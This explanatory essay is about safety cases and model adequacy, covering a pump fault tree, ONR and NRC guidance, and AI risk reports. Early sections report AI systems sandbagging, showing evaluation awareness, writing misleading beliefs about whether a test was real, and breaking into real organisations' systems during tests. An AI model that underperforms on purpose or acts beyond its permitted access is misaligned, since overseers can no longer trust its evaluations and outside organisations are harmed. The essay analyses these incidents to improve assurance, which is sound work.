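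Mistakes in the testing are also harder to notice than they were for the pumps. A flat battery on the manufacturer's test rig makes a good pump look bad, so somebody investigates. In an inability test, a badly written prompt or a missing tool makes a capable system look harmless, and the developer has less reason to investigate a result they hoped for. Goemans and colleagues therefore wanted independent reviewers to read the records of individual runs. They also suggested setting the maximum passing score low enough that the system would not become dangerous if an attacker used a somewhat better technique.

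### Does the system behave the same way outside the test?

Unlike a pump, an AI system may pick up clues that it is being tested, such as an artificial task or a practice network. Developers call this evaluation awareness. A system that recognised the test could behave better than it would in use, or hide what it can do (sandbagging).

Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of how well evidence separates a true claim from a false one gives an idea of how much deliberate underperformance weakens a low score as evidence that a system is incapable. Suppose an incapable system always gets a low score, and a capable one that tries its best gets a low score 5 per cent of the time. The measure is then 0.90. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that a capable system deliberately underperforms, it will get a low score 24 per cent of the time, and the measure drops to 0.61. More exercises won't restore it,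 because a system that hides its ability can do so on all of them.

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the systems of the time could do this. They expected extra training on worked examples to expose a hidden ability unless the system had improved very suddenly, but noted that poor examples might fail to bring it out. Developers have since begun to cover the subject in their own risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 includes a claim about harm from sandbagging, and lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

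The reasoning a system writes down as it works may not reliably show what it believes about a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four security tests in which Claude systems gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In one, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic judged that its actions were consistent with its knowing that the setting was real. When researchers edited the record to make this more obvious, the system acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but still took offensive actions.

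The edited record is also a test, so it can't establish how the system would act elsewhere. But it weakens the argument that the system misbehaved only because it thought the situation was an exercise. It also means that an assessor should not treat a test as realistic just because the system wrote that it believed the situation was real.

### Is the test sealed?

Security tests usually assume that an AI system's actions will stay inside the test environment. In July 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, reached real outside systems during a test at OpenAI. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI responded by tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned training run of one type.

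In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had told Claude it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given it access. The same outside partner built all four tests, so a single source of error could have affected all of them, just as two pumps can fail together if they share an electrical supply.

Anthropic's search for such incidents also depended on an assumption about which tests gave Claude access to the internet. It first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August it discovered that it had missed a set of records where Claude also had access, and one of these contained the fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, most of which it had no reason to suspect, and found nothing else as serious. These four don't include another incident, which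 Britain's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

A system that can look up answers on the internet will tend to score higher than it should. This error is on the cautious side, so internet access does not necessarily make an inability argument too optimistic. The problem for the safety model is that its scope is too narrow. Every scenario in the cyber template begins with a human attacker and a released system, but these incidents happened during testing, and no human attacker had asked the systems to target real organisations. Goemans and colleagues had suggested that future safety cases might have to cover AI systems acting on their own, a possibility they called speculative at the time. An inability argument about cyberattacks would now be hard to make at all for systems that have broken into real organisations.

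An engineer can easily check the assumption that a test is sealed by trying to open an outside website from inside the test environment before the AI system starts. No check this simple can show that a system will behave in use as it does under test. This difference supports an approach in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI systems from a dependability perspective* (2024), which, as Goemans and colleagues summarise it, would use simpler systems to oversee AI functions and keep them safe. An engineer can understand a network barrier well enough to write an adequacy argument for it, though somebody still has to make sure that the barrier is switched on.

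### What a developer states about its assumptions

Anthropic's risk reports are among the most explicit published attempts at this kind of argument. In the August report, Anthropic based its case about misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) on eight numbered claims. The seventh, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is effectively a model adequacy claim.

The third claim is that severe misalignment running through all of a system's behaviour, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it, about experience with earlier systems, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of these particular systems, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic called each of these only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". As with the second argument for the pumps, the support they add depends on whether they share mistakes. If four independent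 arguments each had a 1 in 4 chance of misleading, the chance that all four would mislead together is about 1 in 256. But if a blind spot affects all four 1 time in 10, that chance is at least 10 per cent. Shared mistakes are a concern here because one company ran the experiments, trained the systems and chose most of the tests.

In a document on its next systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the security incidents. Ord and colleagues recommended adjusting a risk estimate for this sort of doubt about its assumptions, but Anthropic expressed the adjustment in words, so a reader can't tell how large it is.

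Outside reviewers have examined some of these arguments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) on the danger of AI systems automating scientific research. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace Anthropic's own entry-level researchers, and that the risk from automated research in any field was therefore very low. This argument used AI research as a proxy for biology, chemistry and every other field, as the cyber template uses exercises as a proxy for real attacks. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the substitution was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of AI systems with human experts in several fields. METR also objected that ruling out full automation was not enough, because an AI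 system could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction.

The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the system had done so well on most of the automated tests that they were no longer informative. On the most important question, the lowest answer employees could choose was a less than 50 per cent chance that the system could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Sixteen such answers would be consistent with a real chance of 1 per cent or 49 per cent. METR (2026) suggested adding an option such as "less than 1 per cent". Five employees had first given a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One never answered the question directly, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

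METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. That is good evidence, but some of it didn't exist when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the system. If a developer releases the next system on an equally thin argument, that system may turn out to be unsafe.

In November 2026 METR reached a similarly mixed verdict on the August report, this time with access to much more private data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the systems covered was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

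In an earlier pilot review, METR also gave Anthropic a checklist to confirm the assumptions that METR expected to be "load-bearing", meaning that the argument would fail without them. This is a sensible way to shorten an assumptions log, though METR could not publish Anthropic's answers.

### The form without the foundations

Many researchers recommend safety cases for AI because dangerous industries already use them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that this reason holds only if AI safety cases also adopt those industries' methods, and they think too few have been adopted. Their main criticism is that AI safety cases tend to begin when the system is finished. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and testing it by firing birds at it is only one check among many. An AI developer who tests a finished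 system and finds nothing alarming has done only the last part of that work.

The security incidents strengthen this criticism because they happened before or outside any public release, so a case limited to release decisions would not have covered them. Anthropic's August report does cover more than release decisions. It includes claims about the use of its systems inside the company and sections on isolation during training and testing.

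Feakins and colleagues also criticised the cyber template for supporting its claim about new kinds of attack directly with evidence, without an argument in between. Core GSN allows this, and the lowest goals in their own example also rest directly on evidence. But the template's evidence falls well short of its claim. A monitoring plan shows that a developer intends to watch for new attacks. To conclude that new attacks pose no unacceptable risk, one also has to claim that the developer would recognise an attack, act in time and be willing to withdraw the system. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence in a claim like this and showed how quickly it falls over such steps.

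Third, some AI safety cases consider only catastrophes, which one research group defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues asked whether a known flaw in a system's goals becomes a hazard only when the resulting harm reaches that threshold. In other industries, engineers identify the hazard first and then estimate how severe its consequences could be.

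Feakins and colleagues propose arguing for safety throughout the system's life, with a record of each hazard, what the developers did about it and what risk remains. For example, a developer could note that the training data contains information relevant to chemical weapons, train the system to refuse dangerous requests, and add a further safeguard because this training is imperfect. This would give assessors more to examine, but they would still lack a design they could reason from. Anyone can work out what giving two pumps separate electrical supplies prevents, but the only way to learn how well refusal training worked is usually to test the system, which again relies on the assumptions about testing. Feakins and colleagues also expected many of the quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for AI.

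The argument for borrowing from industry was also never very strong, since Habli, one of the three critics, had earlier found little empirical work on whether safety cases help.

### Is a weak argument better than none?

Goemans and colleagues admitted that some claims in their template might be false. They defended it by arguing that developers were already reasoning this way, and that writing the reasoning down makes it more rigorous and shows people exactly where they disagree. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contains a simpler inability argument and a similar warning that such a case might not be sound even for near-future systems.

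The reviews of Anthropic's reports are some evidence for this defence. METR could challenge the use of AI research as a stand-in for all research because Anthropic had written it down, and could criticise the survey because Anthropic had named it as the main evidence. Reviewers would have had much less to work with if Anthropic had only announced that the system was safe.

Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects safety cases to harm people's reasoning, and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft is a reason to take this seriously, since it was long and expensive and seems mainly to have confirmed what people already believed. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 would at least make a weak argument look weak. Goemans and colleagues left several of their defeaters for a fuller safety case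 to answer, and under Assurance 2.0 each significant one would leave the top claim unsupported.

A written argument also helps only if somebody independent can read it and publish what they think. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an October review of the misalignment claims by METR staff. They wrote it from the risk report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto it. The reviewers said that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they had changed none of their own conclusions. For METR's November analysis of the pace of Anthropic's research, reviewers saw far more, but readers saw less of what the reviewers relied on. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company had "redacted a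 lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

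## What should an assessor do with a model whose flaws are admitted?

Anthropic admitted weaknesses in the assumptions behind its risk reports, and METR still had to judge whether the risk was low. The assessor of the two pumps is in a similar position. The engineers have said that their fault tree may omit causes, that their figure for common-cause failures is uncertain, and that the manufacturer's pumps never stood idle. An assessor who accepted only correct models would have to reject every fault tree, including this one.

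An assessor can more usefully ask whether the model's known and likely errors could reverse the decision. Suppose the target allows 10 failures in 100,000 demands and the engineers have missed a cause that adds 1. If the fault tree gives 5.2, the system still meets the target after the correction, but if it gives 9.7, the correction puts the system over the target and reverses the decision.

### Errors that would reverse the decision

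In an illustrative example, the design with a diesel pump B gave 5.2 failures in 100,000 demands. For each assumption in that design's tree, the assessor can calculate how wrong it would have to be, with everything else correct, before the system missed its target.

| Assumption | Figure in the tree | The system misses its target beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a pump's failures with a common cause | 2 per cent | 5.2 per cent |
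| Each pump fails on | 1.5 demands in 1,000 | 3.4 in 1,000 |
| The alarm catches a shut valve | 95 per cent of the time | 71 per cent (or less) |
| The water tank is empty on | 1 demand in 200,000 | 1 in 19,000 |
| A cause that the tree omits | None | 1 demand in 21,000 |

The assessor calculates the figure for the alarm from the 20 demands in 100,000 on which somebody has left the valve shut. The other causes add up to 4.2 failures, so the alarm can miss at most 5.8 of those 20.

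The assessor then asks whether an error that large is plausible. The tank would have to be empty ten times as often as the engineers think, which is hard to believe if a technician reads the level every day. The pump figure is more worrying, because rust could more than double it.

The table also shows that the engineers don't have to prove as much. They needed 149 failures of pump A, none of them shared, to show that no more than 2 per cent of failures have a common cause. But the decision would be the same for any share up to 5.2 per cent, which they could show with 57 such failures. They would be unwise to stop at 57, because that would use up the whole margin on one assumption. With 85 they could claim 3.5 per cent. The total would then be 7.5, which leaves room for a cause missing from the model that stops the cooling on up to 1 demand in 39,000.

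The table changes one assumption at a time, but errors can add up, as they did in the original tree. If the common-cause share is 3.5 per cent and each pump fails on 2.25 demands in 1,000, the total is 10.3 and the system misses its target.

The last row of the table is the hardest to judge, because nobody can say how likely such a cause is to exist. The best available evidence is how hard people have looked for one, and whether anyone outside the team helped.

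### What the assessor asks for

To carry out this check, the assessor needs the following from the engineers:

- A statement of what the tree is for, such as "to show that this plant loses its cooling on no more than 1 demand in 10,000". If the operator later uses the tree to justify a second plant, the approval does not carry over.
- A reason for believing each assumption that could reverse the decision. Assumptions that couldn't reverse it need only a line each.
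- Sensitivity results, including results for several errors at once.
- The margin that remains, and a list of the admitted errors that it has to cover.
- The conditions under which the tree applies. For the pumps, these might be separate electrical supplies, a working valve alarm and monthly test starts.
- The events that would reopen the decision, such as a failed start or any change to the wiring.

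Conditions of use can help keep a model's assumptions true. Suppose a reliability report assumes that two pumps have separate power supplies. If the operator writes this into the plant's rules, an electrician has to ask permission before connecting both pumps to one supply. The rule doesn't guarantee that the supplies stay separate, but it makes somebody responsible for this.

The assessor also has more choices than yes or no. If the common-cause share is the only assumption in doubt, the assessor can ask for more records. If the alarm is in doubt, the assessor can approve the plant on condition that a second technician checks the valve after every maintenance job. If the margin is as thin as it was before the diesel pump, the assessor can ask for a design change.

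### What regulators require

British inspectors judge nuclear safety cases against ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), last revised in January 2020. Eight of the principles concern the validity of data and models, and ONR tells inspectors that operators should validate a calculation method before they use it in a safety case. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), consultation on a draft of a new edition opened in July 2026, and ONR expected to publish the final version in December.

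The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), has five principles on calculation methods and models, and ONR could still change them:

1. Models should adequately represent the plant and the processes in it. Operators should validate a model separately for each use, by comparison with experience, experiments or tests where possible and with other models where not.
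2. Operators should show that their data are valid in the circumstances, and should not extrapolate beyond the data's limits without justification.
3. Operators should develop and apply their models under a quality management system.
4. They should study how sensitive the conclusions are to the assumptions, data and methods.
5. They should collect and review data throughout the life of the plant.

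The second principle describes the mistake made with Columbia's foam almost exactly. The first principle's allowance for comparing models is weaker, because both models may contain the same mistake.

Elsewhere in the draft, ONR treats the possibility of common-cause failure, not the number of spare parts, as the limit on a system's reliability. It finds claims of high reliability credible only if the designers have used measures such as diversity (different kinds of equipment, like the diesel pump) and segregation (physical separation, like the separate rooms).

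ONR also wants operators to offset uncertainty with caution, but suggests checking that the caution hasn't accumulated. Suppose an analyst doubles both the pumps' failure figure and the common-cause share as a precaution. The tree then gives 14.8 failures in 100,000 instead of 5.2, and the assessor refuses a system that probably meets its target. The operator may then keep using an older and worse one. ONR prefers best estimates, where practicable, for comparisons with its own risk levels.

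Inspectors are also advised that they may concentrate mainly on the hazard when it is high or when knowledge of the risk is uncertain. For the pumps, this would mean spending less time on how often the cooling fails and more on what happens to the plant when it does. An operator who could show that the plant tolerates an hour without cooling, long enough for someone to open the valve, would depend much less on the tree.

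Most of these principles are guidance for inspectors, not legal duties, and an operator may propose another approach if it is equally safe. But the law requires an adequate safety case as a condition of the site licence.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) comes closer to asking directly whether an error could reverse the decision. Its guidance NUREG-1855, revised in 2017, covers uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessments, which combine fault trees and event trees for a whole plant. It singles out "key" assumptions, those for which a reasonable alternative could affect the decision. An alternative is reasonable if specialists broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as sound as that of the assumption it would replace.

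Testing an assumption only against widely accepted alternatives is a practical way to stop critics from raising endless objections. It works well for the assumption that the pumps fail independently, because every specialist knows the alternative. It works less well for mistakes that specialists share. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA's belief that no large piece of debris could hit the shuttle might have passed this test, because there was no widely accepted alternative to compare it with.

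American rules also cover failures that a calculation of random faults would miss. *Weaving the Web of Assurance* (Karpati, Gao and Carte, 2026) cites a US regulation on the need to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures" in protection systems with duplicated parts. For example, if two control computers run the same software, a design error in it could make both fail at once, and data on worn-out components would not reveal that error.

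### Watching the assumptions in service

An assumption that was true when the assessor approved the plant can later become false. In the draft, ONR expects operators to update the safety case after modifications, incidents and ageing, and to review the original design assumptions periodically. During a period of higher risk, operators should monitor the plant to check that the safety case's assumptions still hold, and some may use a "live" risk model that is updated to match the actual state of the equipment. ONR already accepted in the 2014 edition that extra surveillance could form part of the argument for a short period of higher risk.

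Self-driving vehicles have made such monitoring more urgent, because their makers can't foresee everything the vehicles will meet on the road. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the maker has evidence that the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

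For the pumps, a good claim to monitor is that the alarm catches a shut valve 95 per cent of the time. Suppose a technician tests the alarm every week, and the operator sets a threshold of 8 misses in 52 tests. An alarm that works 95 per cent of the time would exceed the threshold in about 1 year in 1,000. An alarm that works only 71 per cent of the time, the point at which the system misses its target, would exceed it in about 98 years in 100. A year of tests can therefore distinguish a good alarm from a dangerous one. The tests also add risk, because the technician has to shut the valve each time and could leave it shut.

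The common-cause share is at least as important, but the operator can't measure it in this way because shared failures are so rare. The operator can only monitor the conditions that keep the share low, which are separate supplies and different technicians for the two pumps. If a staff shortage leads one technician to service both pumps, the assumption has weakened even though no pump has failed.

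Some researchers want safety cases to change as measurements come in, with live data as some of the evidence. These are called dynamic assurance cases. Diemert's *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026) develops a method called Certus, in which people state their belief in a claim in words, such as "very high", and can make that belief depend on an indicator. The engineer might write that belief in the alarm claim is very high if there have been 8 misses or fewer, and low otherwise. A program then works out how a change in that belief affects belief in the top claim. Before the system goes into use, the team sets the minimum level of belief needed to keep the system operating. If belief falls below that level, people decide how to respond.

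Diemert evaluated Certus with a series of analyses and one case study. These test whether the method gives stable and usable results, which matters given Graydon and Holloway's findings about earlier techniques, but not whether it would catch a false assumption in a working plant before an accident. A live safety case is also as weak as any other against assumptions that nobody wrote down, because no indicator monitors them.

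### Getting people to admit flaws

All of this depends on engineers being willing to tell the assessor what is wrong with their model. If admitting a flaw leads to a refusal or a long delay, they have a reason to keep quiet. But if it has no effect on the assessment, they can copy a standard paragraph about uncertainty into every safety case.

Suppose an operator knows that the valve alarm is unreliable. Admitting it would cost C, say one month's delay while somebody repairs it. If the operator hides the flaw, the assessor finds it with probability p, and the operator then pays for the same delay plus a penalty F. Admission is cheaper on average when

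C < p × (C + F), which is the same as F > C × (1 − p)/p.

If assessors find one hidden flaw in five, the penalty for hiding one has to be equivalent to more than four months' delay. If they find half of them, one month is enough. The regulator can also make admitting a flaw less burdensome, for example by letting an operator who reports the alarm keep running with a technician posted at the valve. If that burdens the operator as much as a quarter of a month's delay, a penalty of just over a week is enough even when assessors find only one hidden flaw in five.

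Real operators don't calculate this coldly, and many have reasons of their own to avoid an accident. More importantly, the calculation covers only flaws that the operator already knows about, and there is evidence that people sometimes prefer not to look for others. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people with experience of real safety cases or similar arguments. Seven described problems of safety culture, such as avoiding a check on the argument because its results might be unwelcome and create more work. A penalty for hiding flaws doesn't affect a team that hasn't looked for any, so the regulator would have to require the search itself, preferably by people who don't answer to the project's manager. ONR does expect independent review and challenge, in proportion to the risk.

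The interviews also suggest that some people treat these arguments as a formality. Twelve of the 19 interviewees said that they or their organisations wrote them to comply with standards, regulations or contracts. All of them had used some method to check their confidence in an argument, but only six described using the results to support a decision to put a system into service. Some may have had jobs that didn't involve such decisions. Still, people have little reason to take care over a finding that can't affect the decision. Colin Tait of ONR similarly said that the 2026 reset of nuclear safety cases was meant to restore them to "a practical tool" for managing risk.

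Assessors could prevent much of the ritual admission of flaws by requiring every admitted flaw to change something. The engineers could reduce the safety margin to account for the flaw, turn it into a condition of use, or set a date for a test. The assessor would send back any admission that led to none of these, such as "The pump data are subject to uncertainty", but would accept "Idle pumps may fail on up to 2.25 demands in 1,000, which raises the total from 5.2 to 7.0."

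The regulator can avoid punishing honesty by treating a flaw more leniently when the operator reports it than when an inspector finds it. The operator gets time to repair a reported flaw while temporary precautions are in place. If the operator hid the flaw, the inspector also treats this as evidence about the rest of the case and checks more of it. ONR already allows inspectors to consider an operator's record when they decide where to look.

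Leniency can't extend to the target itself, or operators could get permission for a danger by admitting it. ONR's treatment of older plants in the draft is a reasonable compromise. A plant whose risk is above ONR's basic limit may continue operating only if the operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term, and inspectors should seek a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as reasonably possible. ONR also warns inspectors about operators who keep extending a temporary period of raised risk because they haven't finished the work.

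Regulators can also create the wrong incentive when the risk is very low. ONR does not seek further improvements at that level, for example when a person's chance of dying in an accident at the site is below 1 in 1,000,000 a year. An operator whose estimate is just above that figure gains from leaving out a doubt that would raise it. But ONR's policy applies only if the estimate is credible, and an assessor can use that condition to challenge an estimate with no stated limitations, which is hard to believe.

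### Do written arguments improve judgement?

The recommendations so far assume that an assessor who reads a written argument judges better than one who doesn't. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, questioned this in 2011 because she worried about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People whose task is to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons why it is, and readers persuaded by the finished argument may then stop looking for problems too. The Nimrod safety case is a good example.

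Habli and colleagues accepted that confirmation bias is a credible risk, but thought that some other objections to safety cases had false premises, such as the claim that engineers only ever write them at the end of development. Engineers certainly don't always do this, but the practice seems common. Karpati and colleagues report that engineers working on digital control systems often assemble these arguments after the fact, choosing from existing design documents and tests. Confirmation bias is likely to be worse then, because the design is finished and changing it would be expensive.

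The usual reply to Leveson is that engineers can write the case against the system into the argument, as defeaters. Twelve of the people Diemert and colleagues interviewed had done this. One recalled that the first attempt turned up "something like 25 problems that we had not seen previously", of which about 12 were hard to fix. This is good evidence that searching for doubts finds real problems. It also supports Leveson, because the team had already written a safety case for each release of the product without noticing the problems. But it is one person's recollection, and there is no record of what the same effort would have found through more testing.

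Safety arguments can contain faulty reasoning other than bias. In 2006 William Greenwell, John Knight and two colleagues published a list of common fallacies in safety arguments, based partly on a survey of real arguments. The list can help a reviewer of the pump case notice, for example, that the engineers have generalised from too few test starts. A list made from a handful of published cases can't show how common such mistakes are, or whether engineers would make fewer of them without a written argument. Arguably, the researchers also found the fallacies only because somebody had written the arguments down.

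Someone still needs to go through the reasoning when a model's flaws are admitted. All 19 interviewees relied on review, though one thought the industry trusted it too much. Only five described checking whether the supporting claims at each step justify the conclusion. They contrasted this with reviews that look mainly at spelling, notation or style. A reviewer who looked mainly at those could pass the original pump diagram, because it is valid GSN.

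Workload is a large part of the explanation, and 13 of the 19 named it as a barrier to checking. Some formal methods are especially demanding. One needs four numbers for every claim at the bottom of an argument and three for every claim above. For an industrial argument with 500 elements, half of them at the bottom, somebody would have to choose 1,750 numbers. Only two of the 19 had used any numerical method on a real system, and 13 had a poor opinion of such methods. These findings support the assessor's approach of concentrating on the few assumptions that could reverse the decision.

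Seventeen of the 19 interviewees said that checking confidence had helped their projects, although three also remembered projects that it had harmed. The interviewers had recruited them through professional contacts, and most had spent years working on such arguments, so the sample probably leaves out people who tried the method and gave it up.

Karpati and colleagues, one of whom works for the NRC but was not speaking for it, describe practical limits that remain even when people mean well. One, which Wilsdorf and colleagues also met in their simulation study, is that an argument drawn as a tree hides links between its branches. For the pumps, the electrical supply affects both the claim about shared causes and the claim about the start signal. An engineer who rewires the plant may correct the first claim and forget the second, and the diagram will still look complete. As the design changes,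 the argument gradually stops matching the plant.

Karpati and colleagues' remedy is to store each fact once, in a network of linked records, and to generate the diagrams from that network. The electrical supply would then have one record, and changing it would flag every claim that depends on it. They call the idea conceptual and experimental, and nobody has yet validated it on an industrial scale.

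Habli and colleagues think the effect of safety cases probably depends on the system. They give two plausible predictions to test. A more rigorous argument would make very little difference for the software in an ordinary aircraft's wheel brakes, which engineers understand well, but it would reduce incidents for software that steers an unmanned aircraft around an airport. They also suggest that safety cases may work mainly by making engineers think about their system. If so, a program that wrote the argument for them would remove much of the benefit.

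If they are right, the full adequacy argument for the pumps may be less useful than it looks, since pumps and fault trees are familiar. The parts about the valve, the idle periods and the shared causes are probably worth writing, because a familiar method could mislead there.

The effect of a written adequacy argument on assessors' judgement is easier to measure than its effect on accidents, which would take years and the cooperation of several companies to test. Researchers could give assessors the original pump tree, which omits the valve, and give half of them a written adequacy argument as well. If 40 per cent of the assessors without the argument and 60 per cent of those with it noticed that something was missing, an experiment with 97 assessors in each group would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If Leveson is right, the group with the argument could do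 worse.
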